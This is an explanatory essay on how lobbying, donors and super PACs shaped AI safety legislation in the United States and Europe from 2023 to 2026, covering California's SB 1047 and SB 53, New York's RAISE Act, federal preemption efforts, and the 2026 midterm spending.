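But companies had been trying to end the tax for more than 15 years, and in 2000 the government had a budget surplus. The Senate ran out of time to act. By the next Congress the surplus had disappeared, and the proposal died in committee even though its supporters had much the same allies and arguments. The surplus therefore seems to have been necessary, but the campaign may have been too, because a surplus does not determine which tax Congress will cut. One could check whether the House also voted to abolish similar taxes that nobody campaigned against that year. If it did, the telephone companies would deserve much less credit.

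House Bill 6 in Ohio meets this standard unusually well because a criminal trial produced records of who paid whom and for what. By contrast, Meng and Rode had to infer lobbying's effect on the 2009 climate bill from share prices and betting odds, which makes their estimate uncertain.

### Issues that never come up

All of this evidence comes from studying decisions. The most effective influence may keep a proposal from reaching a decision, leaving no vote, hearing or draft to examine.

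In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did not do so until 1962. Crenson found that the company had done little open lobbying, and argued that its reputation for power was enough to discourage people from raising the subject. The comparison with East Chicago shows why Gary's delay needs explaining, but it is only suggestive because the cities differed in other ways.

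The 98-issue study had a similar limitation. Lobbyists named the issues they were working on, so the sample could not include a cause that everybody had abandoned. The researchers looked for gaps by comparing their list with the problems Americans told Gallup were the country's most important. The public was especially worried about crime, the economy and education, while lobbyists spent more of their time on health, the environment and transport. None of the 98 issues concerned raising the minimum wage or expanding unemployment benefits.

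That absence has several possible explanations. Poor people have few lobbyists of their own, and liberal citizen groups had concentrated on the environment and consumer protection. Employers may also have deterred legislators from proposing a higher minimum wage. All three would leave the same gap in the list, but only the last would involve employers' influence.

Threats such as Fairshake's raise the same difficulty, because a senator who decides not to introduce a bill doesn't have to tell anyone why. Researchers can look for abandoned drafts or ask former staff, but some legislators would have dropped the bill anyway because they had lost interest or never expected it to pass.

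## Public warning or self-interest: the coalitions for and against AI safety rules

Warnings about advanced AI reached Congress within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, whereas air pollution stayed off the political agenda in Gary for more than a decade after the neighbouring city had acted on it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of an AI bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection,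 quotes both texts in making the case for regulation.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed the May statement, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These executives were warning that their own products might kill everyone, whereas tobacco and oil companies had spent decades playing down the dangers of theirs. Some critics concluded that the AI companies wanted rules that would hurt their competitors. Others blamed a few rich donors for the alarm.

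### Four accounts of the danger

By 2024, the people arguing over American AI rules fell roughly into four groups. The table gives each group's story as its members might tell it.

| Group | Victims | Villain | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and nonprofits that warn of catastrophe | Everyone, including future generations | Companies racing to build systems they cannot control | Required safety tests, licences or a pause |
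| Critics of present harms | People whom biased or inaccurate systems already hurt | Companies that sell faulty systems and talk about distant dangers | Civil rights, privacy and copyright protections |
| Developers that favour some rules | The public, if someone careless builds powerful AI first | Reckless rivals, criminals and hostile governments | Safety standards that careful companies can meet |
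| Investors, open-model developers and other opponents | Start-ups, independent programmers and a country that falls behind China | Alarmists, regulators and big companies seeking protection | Punish misuse and leave development free |

An open model is one that its developer publishes for anyone to download and modify, as Meta did with its Llama models.

Critics who focused on AI's present harms wanted more regulation, but of a different kind. They feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress. Experiments on public opinion have only partly tested this claim. In September 2023, Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a briefing in the Capitol on how AI affects civil rights. When these critics called the fear of extinction speculative, they made the same argument as investors who wanted hardly any rules.

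Supporters of a pause accused large developers of hypocrisy, while supporters of open models accused them of trying to shut out competitors. One reader made this point in a comment on *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, an online discussion of a Politico report.

### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture means shaping rules or regulators in ways that benefit the regulated industry, or some firms in it, but harm the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies want strict rules, such as licences, because these keep newcomers out. Later researchers also apply the term to rules that are too weak. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts an outcome as capture only if it is bad for the public and industry influence produced it. A bad rule that no company lobbied for is therefore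 not capture, and neither is a good rule that companies wanted.

According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is easier in AI policy because innovation is fast, resources are concentrated in a few companies, and officials need to ask those companies how the technology works.

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how a moral campaign and a commercial interest can support the same rule. In his example, Baptists wanted to ban alcohol sales on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained customers when legal shops closed. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that such alliances need not be cynical.

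In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI, calling worried researchers the Baptists and the heads of AI companies the bootleggers. His own firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested in companies that AI rules might burden. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of regulatory capture accusations that serve the accuser's interests, and they include Andreessen's as an example. Even if AI companies would benefit from the rules, the researchers' warnings could still be right, just as the claim that reactors emit no carbon dioxide was true even with the nuclear industry's money behind it.

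### Do developers warn of catastrophe to burden rivals?

The accusation against the leading developers is easier to test as a chain of claims:

1. They publicly stress catastrophic risk.
2. They support binding rules that the risk would justify.
3. Those rules would burden their rivals more than themselves.
4. They stress the risk in order to gain that advantage.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind stressed the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. Meta did not, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed the idea.

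The companies' support for binding rules was much less consistent. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to require licences for the most capable models. But the following month *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Wei and colleagues report that many companies support AI regulation in public but much less in private.

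California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would require developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophe, gave the companies a chance to back an actual law. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement and, after legislators amended the bill, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it, although he owned an AI company by then. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that groups representing the largest technology companies had opposed the bill since February, well before start-ups became vocal, which would be surprising if the bill favored large companies.

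Whether safety rules burden rivals depends on how legislators write them. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, replied that rules limited to the most advanced models would hurt rich companies and help start-ups, which would be exempt. Suppose a rule like SB 1047 costs each covered developer $5 million per model:

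- A developer spending $1 billion on a model pays an extra 0.5 percent.
- A developer spending $100 million pays an extra 5 percent.
- A developer spending $20 million is exempt and pays nothing.

Such a rule would protect the largest developers from challengers just above the threshold, but not from small ones. Raji's objection would apply much better to a licence that everyone needed.

Motive is the hardest part to establish. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI company to protect then, though the belief could become commercially useful later.

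In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts about industry influence. Experts raised the use of AI rules to affect competition in only three interviews, and in two of those they doubted that it was a factor. One said that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer, however, suggested that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to match them. Most interviewees were more worried that the industry would obtain weak rules or none. The channels of influence they named most often were steering the terms of debate (15 interviews), direct advocacy such as lobbying (13) and influence over academics (10). Most did not think that American AI policy had already been captured.

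The sample was small and excluded people then working for companies that develop general-purpose models. RAND, the think tank whose ethics committee approved the study, had also taken money from Open Philanthropy. But even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, reaches a similar conclusion about competition. It says that in recent decades technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that shut out competitors.

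The companies' behaviour fits a different kind of self-interest better. A company that calls for rules looks responsible and gets invited to help write them, and it can still oppose the version that would bind it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, saying that AI safety was a matter for federal law. Supporting the argument about burdening rivals would require evidence that the company then lobbied hard for a strict federal law.

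### Do a few donors manufacture the concern?

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* is the best-known case against the funders. Critics who say donors manufacture concern about AI have to show that a few people pay for much of the advocacy, that their money puts sympathetic staff in the offices that write laws, that few others would worry without that money, and that the donors expect to profit.

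Funding for AI safety work is concentrated. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University and, in the spring of 2023, more than $15 million to RAND.

Open Philanthropy also set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays experts to work in government. Horizon fellows worked for the three senators who led on AI under the majority leader, and for Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing law. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy played no active part in choosing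 or placing them. According to a 2022 document found by Politico, the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, but it also valued "ideological diversity". Senators' offices said the senators made their own decisions.

Horizon named its fellows on its website, so Fortune (2023) went too far in describing the network as "covertly wielding influence". But some of the work was discreet. A RAND researcher sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staffers and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the proposal was not yet final.

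People who don't need the donors' money also worry about catastrophe. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. The following year, current and former employees of AI companies, mostly OpenAI, warned that such companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 percent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers that autumn, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Open Philanthropy has funded AI Impacts, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, so Hinton's resignation is more independent evidence.

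The donors had financial ties to AI companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 and promised to give any returns to philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive is married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, but received no shares for it. These ties are a good reason for disclosure, but spending hundreds of millions of dollars on research and advocacy would be a roundabout way to raise the value of one investment.

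Open Philanthropy's money is much more likely to have made an existing concern more prominent than to have manufactured one. "Manufactured" would be fair if the funders privately thought the danger was small, but nobody has produced evidence that they did. Some oil companies' records, by contrast, suggest that they didn't believe the doubts they raised about climate science. Raji complained that critics of present harms could not match Open Philanthropy's funding or coordination. A researcher could test how much the fellows mattered by comparing offices' bills and hearings before and after a fellow arrived, and with those of similar offices that had no fellow.

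### The opponents' money

Technology companies were paying for congressional staff too. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, describes six AI fellows placed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the programme's money, and a former Microsoft executive who also advised OpenAI had proposed the programme. The companies defended the funding much as Open Philanthropy did, saying they did not choose the fellows or their offices. Horizon gave the association's new programme $150,000, and two senators had fellows from both programmes. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, called both a conflict of interest.

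These companies disagreed about regulation, so the fellowship was not simply a campaign against it. IBM and Meta led the organised opposition in Washington, a loose alliance that also included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The alliance argued that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. Politico credited it with making key lawmakers less worried. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had once said AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent. The lobbyists may have influenced him, but his question was fair and safety advocates needed to answer it.

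The opponents' financial stakes were at least as direct as Moskovitz's. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train large models. Meta's free models put pressure on competitors that charge for theirs. Andreessen Horowitz, which managed $42 billion according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, earns money when its start-ups grow. Industry also hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a finding cited by Wei and colleagues.

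But opponents also had independent support. Many academics rely on open models because they cannot afford to train their own. Some supporters are hard to classify as independent or self-interested. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who criticised SB 1047, had a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, but she had defended academic access to AI for years before that investment.

Industry has kept paying for access to congressional staff. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) reports that a nonprofit whose members include lobbyists for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz paid for visits to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes another trip, on which a dozen aides met companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules.

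### What SB 1047 would have done

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic power.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing power to train. According to the Assembly committee, the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many calculations. The bill also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million giving such a model a large amount of extra training.

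The bill would require a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a redacted safety plan. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and proposed a public computing centre for researchers and start-ups.

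Legislators changed the bill substantially over the summer:

| | June 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Give "reasonable assurance" of safety | Take "reasonable care" |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The attorney general, with a board to approve updated thresholds |
| False compliance statements | Perjury, a crime | No perjury penalty |
| Outside audits | Required from 2028 | Required every year from 2026 |

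Most of these changes made the bill milder, but earlier audits made it stricter.

### Which claims about the bill were accurate?

Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter falsely claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Wiener (2024) explained in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not qualify. Andreessen Horowitz said more carefully that the bill created criminal liability "in some cases". This was true in June, but misleading without the explanation that those cases involved lying to the government.

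The claim that the bill would burden start-ups was mostly wrong about direct costs, since few start-ups spend $100 million on one model. Wiener had added that threshold partly to answer this complaint. But he overstated his case when he said that the bill covered only large labs, "not startups". Some companies still called start-ups, including Anthropic, were spending that much. The bill could also hurt smaller companies indirectly if it led Meta to stop releasing the models they built their products on.

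Opponents had a better argument about open models, although Y Combinator exaggerated when it warned of a "de facto ban". The shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, but developers also had to consider what other people might do to a model after its release. The Assembly committee, which supported the bill, doubted in June that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after someone else had increased its training by nearly a third. The later change to "reasonable care" partly solved this problem.

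The California Chamber of Commerce found a defect in an early version of the bill. Developers could avoid most of the bill's duties by showing that a model was safe, but they had to do this before training it, when there was nothing to test. The committee agreed that this made no sense and deleted the exemption.

Y Combinator was wrong that companies could escape the law by leaving California, because the law applied to any developer doing business there. Wiener was also imprecise when he told the two firms that the state could sue only after a catastrophe. The committee's analysis from two weeks earlier said the attorney general could also act against an imminent threat to public safety.

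Both sides claimed that the public agreed with them. A poll commissioned by the Economic Security Project, the parent of one of the sponsors, found 78 percent support among American voters. The Chamber of Commerce's poll found 28 percent support in California after telling people that small start-ups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars. Most respondents had probably heard little about the bill, so these results mainly show how much the wording mattered.

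Opponents also cited one another. According to *Lies and deception*, an article hostile to Andreessen Horowitz, Nancy Pelosi cited Li and several House Democrats when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the same Democrats. A governor who counted these as separate judgements would have overestimated how many people had studied the bill.

### The veto

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used for risky purposes.

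Investors had complained that the bill might reach small companies, but Newsom worried that it would miss dangerous models because they were small. Addressing his objection could lead to a broader law. He shared the opponents' concern about innovation but did not repeat the claim about jail.

The campaign may still have influenced him. It peaked in the months before his decision, and Pelosi, one of the most powerful Democrats in his state, had joined it. But his message also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor might protect such an important industry without any lobbying, much as officials in Gary seem to have deferred to U.S. Steel. No similar state had passed such a bill without a campaign against it, so there is no good comparison for estimating the lobbying's effect.

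Newsom also announced that he had enlisted AI experts to help the state develop rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A year later he signed another of Wiener's AI safety bills, SB 53.

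## The contest over AI laws in 2025 and 2026

By the time Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, OpenAI and several technology trade associations had asked the federal government to preempt, or override, state laws like it. Federal law had long preempted some state rules on nuclear reactors and cars, but federal agencies regulated both. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so preemption could remove state rules without replacing them.

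### From a moratorium to a federal floor

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which included a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known it contained the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also objected and wanted a federal transparency rule instead. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws that protect children and musicians, but abandoned it a day later because she thought the exceptions were too weak.

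On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

Supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments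 on a policy statement claiming that federal regulation already overrides conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied at each step that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law without Congress.

Butler's argument is strong, but the administration could still put pressure on states. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement that relies on notices to the public. EPIC complained that it dropped important safety and testing requirements. The governor had doubted the original law since the day he signed it, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason for the change.

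In Utah, the White House opposed an AI bill from a Republican state legislator, Doug Fiefia, who used to work for Google. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it passed a House committee without dissent and died in the state Senate after the administration wrote to the majority leader. Despite the White House's opposition to his bill, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June with 69.5 percent of the vote.

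That month Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal law that would preempt state AI laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. State legislators also objected to the preemption. Fiefia was one of 203, from 42 states, who signed a letter against a three-year freeze, and he later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

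In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. It would bar states from imposing new requirements on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI.

After the November election Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Like the Clarity Act, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, so she will have to reintroduce it. With 56 senators in the next Congress, Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to overcome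 a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill they pass.

By the start of December 2026, Congress had still not overridden any state's AI law. The status quo advantage usually helps companies because they want to stop new rules, but it worked against them on preemption because they needed Congress to pass a law.

### "Patchwork" and China, states and children

Supporters of preemption complain of a "patchwork" of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends mostly on his assumption that state laws slow adoption.

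CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a better example when he debated Butler and Fiefia on 1 December. He pointed to laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A small company might well leave a state with such rules. But the "patchwork" argument only supports having a single standard, which can still be strict. Butler told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest protections states have found.

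The other main argument is that rules will let China get ahead. It is persuasive only if a law slows developers substantially, and publishing a safety plan should slow them much less than applying for a licence. Politicians also use the rivalry with China to justify restricting companies. In November 2026 the leaders of both parties in the House supported using the defence bill to limit chip sales to China, and Nvidia stood to lose sales as a result.

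"States' rights" gave Republicans a reason to vote against an industry they would normally support. Fiefia calls states "laboratories of democracy". But few politicians apply the principle consistently. Less than six weeks before the 99–1 vote, Republican senators had voted to take away California's power to require electric cars.

Protecting children is the argument politicians find hardest to oppose. In his order, Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state child safety laws, and the FRONTIER Act also exempts those laws. These exemptions could leave AI safety advocates worse off than they expect, because if Congress exempts rules about children and overrides the rest, states would keep their power to regulate chatbots for teenagers but lose their power over the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the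 federal government.

### How lobbying changed the state laws

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not include SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, shortly after legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. Technology companies had opposed such requirements in other bills.

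New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken or veto it. She signed it in December after negotiating changes that dropped the ban, reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text close to California's. The law remained stricter in one respect, requiring developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

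The changes match what the companies wanted, which is good evidence of influence. But Hochul also had her own reason to copy California, because similar laws in two large states weaken the complaint that state laws form a patchwork. If more states copy the same text, companies will have less reason to ask Congress for relief.

In August 2025, Illinois took a narrower approach and barred companies from offering therapy by AI. The state's association of social workers supported the ban. Social workers had reason to worry about patients, and they also had an interest in keeping software out of their profession. In Connecticut, CCIA asked the governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it.

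### Europe's delay

The European Union already had a general AI law, the AI Act. Most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister and Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, also called for a delay, while the Trump administration criticised European technology rules in general.

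The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Its main reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. This was true, although companies' own experts sat on the committees writing them. Civil society groups accused the Commission of giving in to industry. According to the National Law Review, the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

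### Two networks of super PACs

In the United States, both sides prepared for the midterm elections. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing, and Public First followed a few months later. Each network has one super PAC for Republicans and another for Democrats.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light federal standard | Stricter oversight, including by states |
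| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Republican affiliate | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Democratic affiliate | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Nonprofit that need not name donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (its own figure) |

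The spending figures come from the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Anthropic chose to announce its $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026, but nobody outside the networks can tell how much other money came through the nonprofits.

Like Andreessen and Horowitz, Anthropic has commercial interests at stake. It competes with OpenAI, and it published safety plans before any law required them, so complying with rules like SB 53 takes it little extra work. Its donation could reflect sincere concern about AI, a desire for customers and officials to see it as the responsible developer, or both.

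Leading the Future, like Fairshake, mostly ran advertisements about local concerns. Public First's early advertisements supported two Republicans, Blackburn for her work on children's online safety and Senator Pete Ricketts for trying to keep advanced chips out of China. The side that wanted more regulation therefore used the rivalry with China too.

Bloomberg puts Elon Musk's spending on the elections at more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as the two networks combined.

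### The Alex Bores primary

The networks' most expensive direct fight was over the Manhattan seat of Representative Jerrold Nadler, who was retiring. Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, sought the seat. Leading the Future made him its first target, and Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that the group pledged to spend millions to keep him out of Congress.

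Some of Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir instead of discussing AI laws. Palantir is a data company that sells software to the federal immigration agency, which many Manhattan Democrats detest. The criticism was hard to accept as sincere because one of the group's early backers, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir. Bores said he had left because of the company's immigration work.

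Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. He later told Politico that allying with "the worst parts of the AI industry is just kryptonite for a campaign", though his defeat is the best counterexample.

The result doesn't show that Leading the Future's advertising was twice as persuasive per dollar. Public First needed Bores to win, while Leading the Future would have been satisfied with any other winner. Bores also faced strong opponents, including Micah Lasher, whom Nadler had endorsed, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. Bores might have lost even without any hostile advertisements. Polls taken just before and after each burst of advertising would help separate its effect from his opponents' appeal.

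The campaign served as a threat to other politicians, but it also mobilised supporters of AI safety rules and cost the network donations. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, about three times what the network had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said he would not give again. Companies that depend on scarce researchers may find it harder than cryptocurrency firms to run this kind of campaign, since their staff can object or leave.

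A legislator considering an AI bill could therefore conclude from the race that sponsoring a safety law can attract $8 million in attacks but also $15 million in support.

### The results in November

When Bloomberg published its count, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress had won and two races were undecided, so the group's final total should be between 41 and 43, or 85 to 90 percent. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, or 59 percent. As with Fairshake's win rate, selection skews the comparison, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both networks largely stayed out of contested general elections after fighting each other in primaries.

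Leading the Future lost most of the risky bets it made in November. The largest was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Bloomberg reports that the network spent more than $4.1 million on her, while Miller and colleagues report $4.8 million from a closely linked super PAC called Building the Future. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* mentions only the roughly $2 million from American Mission. It also lists two Republican House candidates, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, who lost after receiving more than $500,000 each. Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC that favours regulation, had spent more than $1 million against Flint.

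The winning candidates backed by Public First included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had helped write Colorado's 2024 law. Public First also spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, survive a primary challenge from the left. Such victories give the network allies in Congress, but they are weak evidence that its advertising won the seats.

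Some winners disappointed their backers before taking office. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who publicly supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. His case is less clear, because Leading the Future also says it wants a federal framework, and the difference between their positions will only appear when he has to vote on one. The group also supported Obernolte in his primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). So far he has not accepted Trahan's stricter version of their bill.

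### What the exit polls asked

Commentators read the election in opposite ways. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) said most voters had told pollsters that data centres were a top issue. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, saying that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. The AP Voter Poll, which Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) summarises, also put other issues first. The polls asked different questions:

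| Poll | What voters had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How much the subject mattered to their vote for Congress | "Crucial" 23%, a "major" factor 33% |
| Cygnal | What drove their vote | AI 1% |
| AP Voter Poll | The top issue facing the country | Most said the economy or the state of democracy |
| NBC exit poll | A new data centre in their community | 76% would oppose it |

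A voter could tell NBC that prices were crucial and data centres a major factor, then tell Cygnal that prices had driven their vote. That voter would count towards NBC's 56 percent but not Cygnal's 1 percent. Together, the polls show that many people cared about data centres but very few put them first, so calling a major factor a "top issue" overstates it.

Published accounts also disagree about the subject of NBC's question. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, say it was about data centres, but Lau and colleagues say it was about AI and data centres. The difference matters because a voter might worry about their electricity bill and have no opinion about AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. American networks have usually shared an exit poll, so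 the CBS figure may not independently confirm NBC's.

NBC also found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. NBC did not ask what kind of harm they expected, so the result includes people who fear for their jobs as well as people who fear human extinction.

### Data centres and the national swing

Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that voter support for building data centres across the country fell from 65 percent in March 2025 to about 36 percent in April 2026. Mentioning AI made little difference. Support was 35 percent when the question described data centres as powering AI and 37 percent when it did not.

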